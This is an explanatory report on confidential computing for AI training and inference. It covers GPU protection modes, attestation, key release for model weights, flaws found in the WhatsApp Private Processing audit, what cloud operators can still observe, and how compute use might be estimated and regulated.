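The number of GPUs that can share one protected space has grown quickly. As late as August 2025, NVIDIA supported only one Blackwell GPU per CVM, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). A server could run several CVMs at once, but their GPUs couldn't exchange data directly. Hopper GPUs had an eight-GPU mode, but it worked only on one type of air-cooled server. Blackwell has since gained its own eight-GPU mode.

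According to the same notes, NVIDIA's automatic replacement of encryption keys didn't yet work on Blackwell or in the eight-GPU Hopper mode. A tenant who wanted new keys in the Hopper mode had to shut down the CVM and start it again. Training runs save their progress regularly, so a restart wastes time without ruining the run.

Rubin raises the limit to a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA claims the rack runs at nearly normal speed, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements don't cover it. A rack is still tiny compared with the clusters used for frontier training. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 eight-GPU servers or about 1,400 of these racks. A job that took that cluster 90 days would take a single rack of similar chips more than 340 years.

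### The network between servers

NVLink encryption protects data only while it travels over NVLink connections. Beyond them, the data travels over network cables and switches that usually belong to the operator, who can record whatever passes through. To hide a large training run, the tenant has to encrypt this traffic inside one protected space and decrypt it inside another. Each machine also has to check the other's signed report before sharing a key, or the operator could add a fake server to the cluster and receive the data.

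Large clusters normally use a feature called *GPUDirect RDMA*, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode is designed to stop outside devices from doing this, and NVIDIA lists the feature as incompatible. Asad and Grunseid confirm that it was still blocked on their Blackwell server in 2026. They describe the detour that the data must take instead:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and passes it to its own CPU.
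2. The CPU sends it over the network to the CPU of the other server.
3. The second CPU passes it to the receiving GPU over another encrypted link.

The software in the two CVMs has to add its own encryption for the middle step. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure any of this, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose many servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model on different data and average their proposed weight changes after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each of a server's eight GPUs holds about 10 gigabytes of changes. With a standard averaging method, each GPU sends and receives about twice that amount.

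Moving 20 gigabytes between a GPU and its CPU would take about 0.4 seconds each way at the unencrypted speed and between 2 and 6 seconds at the two encrypted speeds. A whole training step lasts 15.8 seconds. Programmers would try to run the transfers during the arithmetic, but confidential mode tends to make the GPU wait for its copies to finish. They could also use larger batches so that the servers synchronise less often. The slowdown could be anywhere from small to larger than everything measured inside the server, and somebody needs to run an experiment to measure it.

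Blackwell's planned direct access to CVM memory should remove the detour if the network card also supports it, but the feature wasn't yet available on Asad and Grunseid's system. For Rubin, Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reports that a separate NVIDIA processor, BlueField-4, handles networking, storage and security as part of the rack's confidential computing. BlueField-4 seems suited to protecting traffic between racks, but the report gives no speed for that traffic.

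### What customers can rent

Several cloud companies now sell or support protected GPUs, mostly in small units. The cloud company Corvex claims that it put protected eight-GPU Blackwell servers into production in March 2026, according to a summary in BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. Google offers confidential computing to all customers on its G4 virtual machines, which use Blackwell GPUs, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026).

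In October 2026, NVIDIA also introduced *Confidential Bare Metal*, which lets an AI developer rent whole physical servers and manage the software itself. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing now covers racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU. Grace can't run a CVM, so these racks must keep the operator out another way. Sina mentions hardware isolation, signed reports and access controls, but doesn't explain how they replace the missing CPU protection. A tenant should probably not assume that a protected Grace rack is as secure as a CVM.

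| Provider | Protected hardware | Size of one server or rack | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvex | HGX B200 | 8 GPUs | In production, by its own account |
| Google | G4, with Blackwell GPUs | Not stated | Generally available |
| Google | A4X Max, with GB300 NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Sina reports support, while dpa-AFX describes rack-scale protection as planned |
| Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale | Not stated | Not stated | Sina reports support |

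Neither Sina nor dpa-AFX reports how many protected servers or racks a customer can join into one cluster. Google aims to install up to 960,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in its data centres, but that total doesn't show how many can be joined in a protected cluster.

Vendors also sell mainly to customers who want to use or adapt an existing model. NVIDIA presents the technology as a way to protect data and models during inference and *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), though it also lists training data among the things protected. AMD similarly markets the first protected version of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, for inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

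### The bill for a protected run

A hypothetical run on 100,000 GPUs that would last 90 days without protection uses 100,000 × 90 = 9 million GPU-days. If confidential mode makes every step 13% longer, as in the first training test above, the run needs 9 million × 0.13 = 1.17 million extra GPU-days and finishes almost 12 days late. To still finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 13,000 more GPUs, assuming the work divides perfectly among all of them.

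With the 11% overhead from the mixture-of-experts model, the extra computing time falls to 990,000 GPU-days. With the 24% from the 8-bit test, it rises to 2.16 million, and the run finishes more than three weeks late. All three figures assume that a result from eight GPUs holds for 100,000 and that the detour between servers adds no time. The second assumption is almost certainly too optimistic, so the real overhead would probably be higher.

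A company racing its competitors might well refuse to accept a delay of two or three weeks unless it was seriously worried about theft. But a developer hiding a run that a treaty forbids would have a much stronger reason to accept the delay, and probably would.

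## What attestation proves, and to whom

*Attestation* lets a tenant check that confidential mode is on, which is necessary because the operator controls the switch and could lie about it. The hardware measures the firmware, settings or software it has loaded, signs the results with a key that the operator can't reach, and returns the signed report to whoever requested it. Each *measurement* is a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the component. Changing one bit of the component changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different component with the same hash.

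Confidentiality hides the workload from the operator, while attestation lets an outsider check something about the machine. A machine can have either without the other. If it encrypted its memory but couldn't attest, the tenant would have to trust the operator's claim that the memory was encrypted. A machine that attested perfectly could still be running a program that posts all its data on the internet. Gloria Z gives a milder example, in which a user runs a personal AI assistant in a protected part of Amazon's cloud and confirms by attestation that it is the right software. The assistant gets its answers from Anthropic's Claude, so it sends the user's prompts out of the protected space to Anthropic, even though the hardware is working perfectly.

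Privacy depends on attestation. If the operator could swap the tenant's program for one that leaks its data, encrypting the memory would not protect that data.

### The GPU's report

The GPU doesn't sign its reports directly with the unique identity key that NVIDIA burned into it at the factory. According to Gu and colleagues, it combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the *attestation key*, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. The tenant's checking program, the *verifier*, can run inside the CVM. It works through these steps:

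1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the Attestation Certificate and the Device Identity Certificate, and the driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root Certificates. ("Model" here means the model of chip.)
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't slip in a false one.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
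4. It requests the GPU's report and checks the signature against the Attestation Certificate.
5. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. These files have their own certificates, which the verifier also checks.
6. It compares the report's measurements with the reference values.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or its configuration. If any hash doesn't match its reference value, the verifier concludes that the GPU isn't in the expected state. If they all match, the tenant can mark the GPU as ready for work.

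A signature doesn't show when the GPU made the report. An operator could record a good report, change the GPU's settings, and hand over the old report the next time the tenant asks. The standard defence is a *nonce*, a random number that the verifier picks for a single request. The hardware includes this number in the data it signs. An old report contains the wrong number, so the verifier rejects it.

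The attestation report identifies the GPU's firmware, driver and settings, including whether the developer-tools setting is on. It doesn't identify the AI model or the job. A careful tenant runs the whole check before sending the GPU any weights or data, so neither is there to measure yet. Two H100s with the same firmware and settings could produce matching measurements even if one then trained a frontier model and the other classified photographs.

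NVIDIA also supplies nearly everything the verifier relies on: the identity key, the certificates, the reference values and the revocation service. Someone who distrusts NVIDIA therefore gains little from the check.

### The CVM's report

The program that directs the GPU runs in the CVM, and the CPU produces a separate report about that. It measures the virtual machine's memory as it stands at launch, before any of the tenant's software runs. The initial memory may contain only a small boot program, which then has to measure or check whatever it loads next. In a *measured boot*, each stage adds to a running record. With R for the record, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values together, the usual rule is

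R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ H(next component)).

The final value depends on every component and on their order. Software that loads later can add to the record, but it can't remove an earlier entry.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit of WhatsApp's AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains how AMD's version works. An AMD CPU signs the attestation report with a key that is unique to that chip and to one security patch level of its firmware, and AMD issues a certificate for the key. The attestation report also includes the CVM's launch policy, such as whether the host may debug it.

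The report also has a field that the CVM's own software can fill in. WhatsApp's service uses it for the hash of the public key on its encrypted connections, so the user's phone can check that its connection ends inside the CVM described by the report. Otherwise, the operator could forward a genuine report from a protected machine while sending the user's data to an unprotected one.

### Putting the two reports together

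A tenant needs attestation reports from both the CVM and the GPU, because a compromised CVM exposes the GPU's work, and a well-protected CVM could still send all the tenant's data to a GPU whose protection is switched off.

One method is for the CVM to check the GPU. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil does this for its private AI service. A boot program runs first inside the CVM, checks the configuration, fetches the reports from any attached GPUs, and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs. The CPU's measurement identifies the boot program. A customer who has read the program's code and seen that it rejects badly configured GPUs can conclude that the GPU passed.

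This works only if the program performs the check. In WhatsApp's design, one CVM was supposed to verify the GPU reports that other CVMs had gathered. But Hess and colleagues found that the CVMs running the language models did not verify NVIDIA's GPU attestation, and rated this a high-severity problem. They list it as resolved, but recommend another review of the GPU attestation system once Meta has fully implemented it.

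### Releasing the keys

Attestation lets the tenant withhold secrets until the right software has started, but it can't stop an operator from starting the wrong software. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out a design for doing this with an AI model that runs on somebody else's servers, though it doesn't describe a service that Anthropic runs.

The operator's machine starts a TEE containing a general-purpose program for loading and running models, plus an encrypted copy of the weights. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, puts the public one in its attestation report, and sends the report to a key server over an encrypted connection. The key server checks the report, encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key, and sends the encrypted key back. Only the program in the TEE has the matching private key, so only that program can decrypt the weights.

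The messages pass through the operator's proxy software, but the operator can't read them. Even a copy of the report would reveal little, because a hash identifies software only to somebody who already knows what the software's hash should be. In this design the operator would recognise the loading program's hash, since all the parties are supposed to be able to inspect that program, but the same program can load many different models. The operator could therefore confirm that the agreed loader had started, but couldn't tell which model was in it.

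The location of the key server matters a lot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options:

| Location of the key server | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Easy to use, and may already support attestation | The cloud company, or a thief with the model owner's administrator account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the model owner controls | Nobody at the cloud company can edit the rules | The owner has to build a secure key server and check reports correctly |
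| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

They read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring the third option. They also recommend logging each use of the key server, which would give the model's owner, but not necessarily the operator, a record of when machines unlocked the weights.

The rules for releasing keys need regular updates too. When a developer publishes a new version of its loading program to fix a security hole, the old version can still produce a valid report. An attacker could start the old version, obtain the keys and exploit the hole. To prevent this, the key server has to stop accepting the old version's measurement.

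### When the user is not the tenant

Apple, Google and Meta have built AI services that use attestation to reassure the public. Gloria Z describes a common pattern in which the user's device checks a report from the company's server, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Apple and Google both mention extending the protection to AI chips in their designs. The companies also have to publish logs or provide some way to audit the software, because a hash is useless to a user who can't find out which software it came from.

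WhatsApp's Private Processing service summarises messages and suggests replies. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that nobody outside a conversation can read its messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". This is hard to guarantee because Meta runs the machines and wrote the software. Users need to know both that Meta's program is unaltered and that it keeps the messages private.

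A request goes first to Fastly, an outside company that removes the user's internet address. It then travels through Meta's network to a CVM called the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator passes the messages to a second CVM, which runs the language model on an H100. The Orchestrator then sends the answer to a third CVM for checking. The phone verifies only the Orchestrator's report and relies on the Orchestrator's software to verify everything behind it, including the GPUs.

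The phone app also won't connect without proof that the Orchestrator's measurement is in a public log monitored by Cloudflare, another outside company. According to NCC Group (2025), a second firm that Meta hired to assess the service, the log also contains hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model. Meta can't remove entries from the log, so in principle it can't run a special version of the software for a few people without leaving a public record.

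Meta also makes the app that performs these checks, so users who suspect Meta of tampering with its servers would want somebody independent to examine the app as well.

### Settings left out of the measurement

Meta hired Trail of Bits to audit the system before launch. Six consultants spent February 2025 on it, with full access to the source code and the machines. They reported 28 issues and rated eight as high severity. All eight concerned attestation or the public records that support it. None was a way to break the memory encryption, although the auditors did not attempt physical attacks. They found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing.

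Two of the eight involved data that influenced the CVM but was missing from its measurement. In the first, the host supplied a virtual disk of settings and certificates at startup. One file on the disk set *environment variables*, which are settings that programs read when they start. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load extra code first. An insider at Meta could have set this variable and put malicious code on the same disk, disguised as one of the files that prove a log entry. The code would have run with full administrator rights and could have replaced the service with a version that copied out messages.

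The measurement covered neither the setting nor the disguised file, so the phone would have received a valid report. The CVMs with GPUs had the same flaw. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these settings and checks for dangerous variables.

The second flaw was in the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables when a virtual machine starts, and they can contain small programs. The auditors wrote a table describing a fake device, loaded it through the hypervisor, and confirmed that it had written a value of their choice into the CVM's memory. An attacker could have stolen messages or encryption keys the same way, again without affecting the report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that Meta has since built a custom bootloader that checks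 the tables' signatures, so tampering now changes the measurement.

A hash can also cover the right files in the wrong way. Meta keeps its model weights and prompts private, and logs one hash for each folder of them. Hess and colleagues found that this hash covered the files' contents but not their names. For a folder with two files, A and B, in alphabetical order, it was

H(H(A) ‖ H(B)).

Suppose file A contains the prompt for long conversations and file B the prompt for short ones. Someone could give A a name that the software ignores and give A's old name to B. The hash would stay the same as long as the files' alphabetical order did, but the service would use the wrong prompt for long conversations. An insider could also include a file that looks unused, so that reviewers skim over it, and then rename it so that the service loads it as a model.

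Hess and colleagues' summary lists this problem as resolved, but their detailed table of fixes marks it unresolved. Meta's response fits the table better, because it describes longer-term mitigations as still under consideration. Meta argues that the private files can't run code and that its internal controls make the attack difficult. The auditors rated the problem low severity.

Gloria Z warns of a similar mistake with model weights. If a hash leaves out how the weights fit together, two models that behave very differently could have the same hash. A developer who wants a report to identify a model therefore has to design the hash carefully, and the measurement has to include the software that calculates the hash.

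Even a complete launch measurement describes only the start of a run. An attacker who exploits a bug in the CVM's operating system an hour later can change the CVM's programs without changing the measurement. A program can also be part of the measured software without the CVM ever running it.

### Mistakes in checking the report

Some of the other serious problems were on the side that receives the attestation reports. WhatsApp's original reports had no nonce, so an attacker who broke into a CVM once and stole its private key could have set up a fake server on an ordinary computer, presented the CVM's old report, and received messages from any phone that connected. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in each report.

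The phone also checked that AMD's firmware was up to date by reading the version number in the report. Compromised firmware could have put any number there. AMD's certificate for the signing key contains the true patch level, which the firmware can't forge, so the phone now compares the reported version with the one in the certificate.

Another problem was that the phone accepted a report from any suitable AMD chip, including one outside Meta's buildings. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines, which Hess and colleagues consider a partial fix.

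Trail of Bits slightly overstates Meta's fixes when it writes in its 2026 article that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. According to the audit, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight open. The eight open issues were all of low or informational severity, but two of the four partly resolved ones were of high severity.

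The audit is fairly encouraging about the technology, because the flaws were ordinary engineering mistakes and most were fixable within months. But Meta is rich and has a strong reason to get this right, and its system still had eight serious flaws shortly before launch. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes, which seems likely.

### Code that somebody else wrote

Even if the measurement is complete and the phone checks it correctly, the user still has to find out what the measured software does. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a *reproducible build*, a process that produces the same file every time. Each party can then build the program from the source and compare its hash with the one in the report. Without a reproducible build, specialists can use analysis tools to compare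 the finished program with the source, or the parties can agree to use a program that a trusted outsider has already checked.

WhatsApp's software didn't have a reproducible build. Hess and colleagues describe how one Meta engineer could have exploited this through the bootloader, the program that starts the CVM and checks the hashes of the parts it loads. The bootloader normally compares all 32 bytes of each hash. The engineer makes a version that compares only the first four and includes it in a routine update. Meta approves the update, and its measurement goes into the public log. Four bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so the engineer can generate malicious files until the first four bytes of one file's hash match the expected ones. Matching all 32 bytes would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is infeasible.

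The altered bootloader would behave normally in every routine test. The auditors thought even people at Meta were highly unlikely ever to discover such a change. Meta has since automated its builds and started recording which source code each program came from. The auditors call this a partial fix because outsiders still can't reproduce the whole system.

The audit's standard, "eventual transparency", allows malicious code to run for a while, as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. The risk of discovery might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it does not protect people whose messages the code copies before anyone notices.

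The public can't inspect Meta's model weights, because Meta shares them only with contracted reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Weights should be plain data, but Meta originally stored them in a format that can also contain executable code, so a malicious file could have taken over the program that loaded it. Meta has fixed that problem, but the public still has to rely on the reviewers for any assurance about the files.

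### What a valid report supports

The table assumes that the chip vendors' signing keys are safe and that the verifier makes all the checks described above.

| Claim | Does a valid report support it? |
|---|---|
| The GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip | Yes |
| The GPU has a particular version of NVIDIA's firmware and is in confidential mode | Yes |
| The CVM started with particular software | Yes, for everything in the measurement |
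| The user's encrypted connection ends inside that CVM | Yes, if the report includes the connection's key and a fresh nonce |
| The CVM is using a GPU that passed its own check | Only if the CVM's measured software makes that check |
| No harmful setting changed how the software behaves | Only if the measurement covers the settings or the measured software checks them |
| The software is still running as it was at launch | No, because a later attack can change it |
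| The software keeps the user's data private | No, somebody has to review the source code and match it to the measurement |
| A particular AI model is running | No, unless the measured software checks the weights and adds their hash to the report |
| The job is inference and not training | No, unless a review shows that the measured software can't train a model |
| The machine belongs to a particular company | No, unless the verifier has a reliable list of that company's chips |
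| No other machine is doing undeclared work | No |

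## What the operator still sees

The operator of a protected machine can't read the tenant's data or code, but it still rents out the chips, supplies their electricity and carries their network traffic. It therefore knows who is paying, how many chips are involved, how they are connected and how long they run. This reveals very little about most jobs, but a very large training run is harder to hide because hardly any other job needs tens of thousands of connected GPUs for months.

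### The circumstances of a job

| What the operator knows | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity and payment details | Who signed the contract | Who is behind a front company, or what the job is for |
| The number and type of chips | Whether the customer could train a large model | Whether the customer is training one |
| The network layout | Which machines could work on the same job | Whether they are doing so |
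| The length of the rental | With the number of chips, an upper limit on the computing done | How the customer divided the time between jobs |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips are busy, and roughly how busy | Which program they are running |
| The volume, timing and destination of network traffic | Which machines exchange data, how regularly, and how much goes to the internet | What the data is |

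*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers. It found that the companies already collect most of this information to bill accurately and keep their equipment working.

The customer's identity is the easiest item to fake. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. This is practical because few customers need enough chips to train a frontier model. It might still fail against a government that sets up a front company and issues it genuine documents.

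The number of chips and the length of the rental are much harder to fake, because the operator doesn't rely on the customer for either. The operator installed the GPUs, and its hypervisor still assigns them to CVMs when confidential mode is on.

Encryption hides what servers send each other, but not how much they send or when. In the earlier example of servers training copies of a 41-billion-parameter model, each server would send about 160 gigabytes roughly every 16 seconds, assuming the transfers caused no delay. The operator's network records would show all the servers doing this at the same time. A tenant could blur the pattern by sending dummy data or synchronising less often, but Heim and colleagues expect that kind of disguise to slow the job down.

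The operator sees less of the traffic inside a server, because in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper mode that traffic stays on NVLink and never reaches the operator's network. The operator should be able to record even less from a Rubin rack.

Internet traffic also gives clues about the workload. A public chatbot exchanges data with its users all day, while a training run can go for weeks with little outside contact. But a company using a finished model internally, for example to write training data for the next one, might also have little internet traffic.

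### Which chip readings get out

*Telemetry* is the set of readings that a chip or data centre produces about itself, such as power, temperature and *utilisation* (the share of its capacity in use). These readings would help an operator work out what a GPU is doing. NVIDIA's documents don't make fully clear which of these readings the operator can still get in confidential mode.

The main uncertainty is which readings the management controller can still access as "card health", because Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list them. Temperature is probably included, since technicians need to know if a card is overheating. Power might be too, but utilisation seems less likely.

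According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a page about the company's own eight-GPU H100 server, the management controller can report temperature, power and cooling readings, and the health of parts such as fans and power supplies. The page doesn't specify whether these readings include each GPU's power, or whether confidential mode changes any of them. Gu and colleagues found register fields that were still visible to the host. Some of these could also be sensor readings, but their scan couldn't show that.

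The host's other usual source of readings is the GPU driver. In an operations guide for its confidential GPUs, NVIDIA (2025) tells operators not to install that driver on the host. A placeholder driver hides the GPU from the host's operating system so that a virtual machine can take it over, and the real driver runs inside the CVM. Readings that depend on the driver are therefore probably available only to the tenant. An ordinary virtual machine with a whole GPU to itself also takes over the chip, so this limit is not specific to confidential mode.

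Even the tenant cannot read performance counters. The operations guide says that in confidential mode, firewalls block NVIDIA's own profiling tools and a standard function for timing work on the GPU becomes inaccurate. A tenant would therefore have fewer detailed measurements to show an inspector than on an ordinary machine.

| Reading | Operator, in confidential mode | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by the whole server or rack | Yes, with a meter | Only if the operator shares it |
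| Temperature of each GPU | Probably, as card health | Probably, through the driver |
| Power used by each GPU | Unclear | Probably, through the driver |
| Utilisation of each GPU | Probably not | Probably, through the driver |
| Performance counters | No | No |

The uncertainty about each GPU's power may not matter much for a large training run, because the operator can meter the cable that feeds a server or rack, and no setting on the GPU can prevent this. The server's total power is a fair guide to what a tenant's chips are drawing if that tenant has all eight GPUs, but a poorer one if several tenants share the server.

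### Control messages in plaintext

Someone who controls the host can also learn from the unencrypted control data that Gu and colleagues found. When the driver exchanges commands and status reports with the GPU System Processor, most of their metadata is in plaintext, including sequence numbers, checksums and markers showing which message comes next. The person can't read a command, but can see when the driver sends one and whether the GPU has dealt with it.

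Timing also reveals a little about the size of transfers. Over the life of one test CVM, the team recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and this processor (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took substantially longer. An observer could therefore tell some large transfers from small ones, but could learn little about the exact size of a small one.

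The host can also see the commands for wiping freed memory, because the driver signs them without encrypting them. And it can tell when the GPU has logged a new memory error, though Gu and colleagues consider this a low risk because such errors are rare.

They conclude that these leaks could help somebody infer how a computation behaves and, in some cases, interfere with it. They reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and making the timing depend less on size.

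These findings don't show that an operator could tell a training run from running a chatbot. The transfers that Gu and colleagues timed were management traffic, not the CUDA traffic that carries the weights and training data. NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons to fix the leaks, so an inspector would be unwise to rely on them.

Other customers on the same server might also learn something. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer on one GPU can sometimes detect when a language model is running on another GPU and estimate the length of its answers. The two GPUs compete for the same host memory, so one customer's activity slows the other's. The estimates correlated at 0.99 with the true lengths, but the full method failed on about a third of new runs. A commercial-style serving system with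 irregular transfers leaked too little to use.

The attack got past the usual software barriers between customers. It is unclear whether it would also work against confidential mode. Encryption alone might not stop it, because the attacker measures delays rather than reading the other customer's data. The attack matters less for a large training run, where one tenant would normally rent the whole server.

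### The cloud company as intermediary

Heim and colleagues want governments to use this information. Governments mostly learn about large training runs from what AI companies choose to report, and the companies may have reasons to leave things out. But many AI companies rent their chips, so the company that rents them out also knows something about each run.

Airlines already keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board certain people, and banks must look out for money laundering. Heim and colleagues propose similar duties for cloud companies, which would protect AI models from theft, keep records of large customers, check some of what those customers say, and cut off customers who break the rules. The same duties would apply to an AI company that runs its own data centres, so that it couldn't escape them by calling its use of the chips internal. That company, however, would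 be monitoring itself.

Their central technical claim is that a cloud company can work out two things from non-confidential information: what type of job a customer is running, and how much computing it has used. They present confidential computing as a possible addition, which might one day let a customer prove further details, such as whether a training run used a particular dataset, without showing the operator the data. But confidential mode also removes some of the information that their basic proposal uses. Their process for identifying the type of job has roughly five steps:

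1. **Find the customers with enough chips to train a frontier model.** This works as before, because it needs only the operator's own records.
2. **Ask those customers what they are doing.** This also works, although a customer can lie.
3. **Compare the answer with electricity use and network traffic.** This mostly works. The operator can measure both, but it can't see the traffic inside a server.
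4. **Compare the answer with readings from inside each server, such as utilisation and memory traffic.** This mostly fails, for the reasons given above, unless the tenant agrees to share its own readings.
5. **Investigate doubtful cases.** This becomes much weaker. A court could order the operator to hand over what is in memory, but on a protected machine that would be ciphertext.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips, with fairly constant utilisation, regular communication patterns and little internet traffic. An operator could still count the chips and measure the internet traffic exactly. It would have to infer utilisation from electricity use, and it would see communication between servers but not within them. This evidence is probably enough to justify questioning a customer, but not to prove that the customer lied. Researchers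 have trained classifiers to recognise jobs from such data, but mostly on cleaner data than a commercial data centre would produce.

The proposal's enforcement step survives confidential mode completely, since the operator can still switch a job off.

### Estimating the computing power used

The second half of the claim, about the amount of computing, holds up better. Heim and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. In its simplest form, the estimate is

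C = N × P × U × T,

where C is the total number of operations (single additions or multiplications), N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, U is the utilisation and T is the time in seconds.

They give an example based on 10²⁶ operations, the level at which an American executive order of 2023 required a report on a training run. A customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. They don't state the peak speed in this example, but it follows from the other numbers. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so

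P = 10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁴,

or about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip.

On a protected machine, the operator still knows N and T exactly. It can't see U directly, and this makes a big difference to the answer:

| Assumed utilisation | Operations by 60,000 H100s in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 34% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

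The same rental record could therefore belong to a customer well below the 10²⁶ threshold or well above it. Electricity use would narrow the range, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. But power doesn't rise in exact proportion to performance, and Heim and colleagues suggest calibrating the estimate for each type of device. An operator could do this by running jobs of known size on its own servers before renting them out.

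Confidential mode also lowers utilisation slightly. In Asad and Grunseid's first training test, each step took 13% longer with it on. The same slowdown would cut a run's utilisation from 34% to about 30%, and its total compute over 90 days would fall to roughly 8.8 × 10²⁵. An operator who assumed 34% would wrongly conclude that the customer had crossed the threshold.

The peak speed is uncertain too, because a chip can usually work faster with less precise numbers, and the operator can't see which number format the tenant chose. If the tenant used a format that ran twice as fast, every figure in the table would double at the same utilisation.

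These problems matter much less when the operator only needs an upper limit. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Even at 100% utilisation, those GPUs could perform only 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. With a number format twice as fast, the limit would be 9.8 × 10²⁵, still just below the threshold. The operator can clear this customer without knowing anything about the job. Most customers are far smaller, so a regulator could ignore nearly all of them.

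An upper limit can't show what a large customer did with its chips. The customer with 60,000 GPUs might have trained one model or twenty smaller ones, or answered questions from the public for three months.

A customer could also try to stay below the limit at any one provider by splitting a run. It might train for 30 days with one provider, save the unfinished model, and continue with a second and then a third, so that each recorded only a third of the total. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank deposit so that no single payment is large enough to report. They suggest watching the rate of computation as well as the total. In the example above, 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Each provider would see that the customer had enough chips for a reportable run, even if the customer left after a month.

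This works if each company reports the rate and somebody compares the reports. It doesn't help if one of the three providers is in a country that won't share the reports, which is one reason Heim and colleagues think the scheme would need international support.

### What the law asks of cloud companies

The United States nearly made some of this compulsory. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed cloud companies to alert the government when foreign customers trained powerful models that could be used for malicious activity. The Secretary of Commerce was to set the compute threshold for reporting. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

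The Commerce Department had already proposed a rule in January 2024 to implement the cloud provisions. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, says a company would have had to report the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. In confidential mode, an operator would still have the customer's details but could not be certain that the job was a training run.

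The proposed rule also implemented an earlier order from the first Trump administration, so revoking Biden's order removed only part of its basis. Lu still called it a draft rule in autumn 2025. Its status since then is unclear, so it is safer to treat it as a proposal than as a binding requirement.

Lu also reviews other legislation that uses compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets strict requirements for models that pose "systemic risk", but these apply to the model's developer, not to a company that only rents out the chips. A California bill that also used a compute threshold was vetoed. Lu names no American law then in force that required cloud companies to report large training runs. Unless a later rule has changed this, an American operator in 2026 could know that a customer had used 60,000 GPUs for three months and have no legal duty to tell anyone.

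Cloud companies have older duties to report some kinds of customer activity. Heim and colleagues mention laws that require them to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. Confidential mode makes even this harder, because the operator can't read the material it would need to scan.

### Whether a government could demand more

Lu argues that confidential computing strengthens a customer's legal as well as technical protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and its protection depends partly on whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally have less protection for information they hand over to a company. Lu thinks customers who use encryption and confidential computing can still reasonably expect the content of their data to stay private, because they have taken deliberate steps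 to stop the company from reading it. However, the doctrine may still leave records of computing use with little protection.

She also considers an order that forces a cloud company to build a way to decrypt its customers' data. She argues that computer code is a form of expression, so such an order would probably violate the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. The cloud company also couldn't build a reliable backdoor without the chip vendors, so a government would probably have to pressure the vendors instead.

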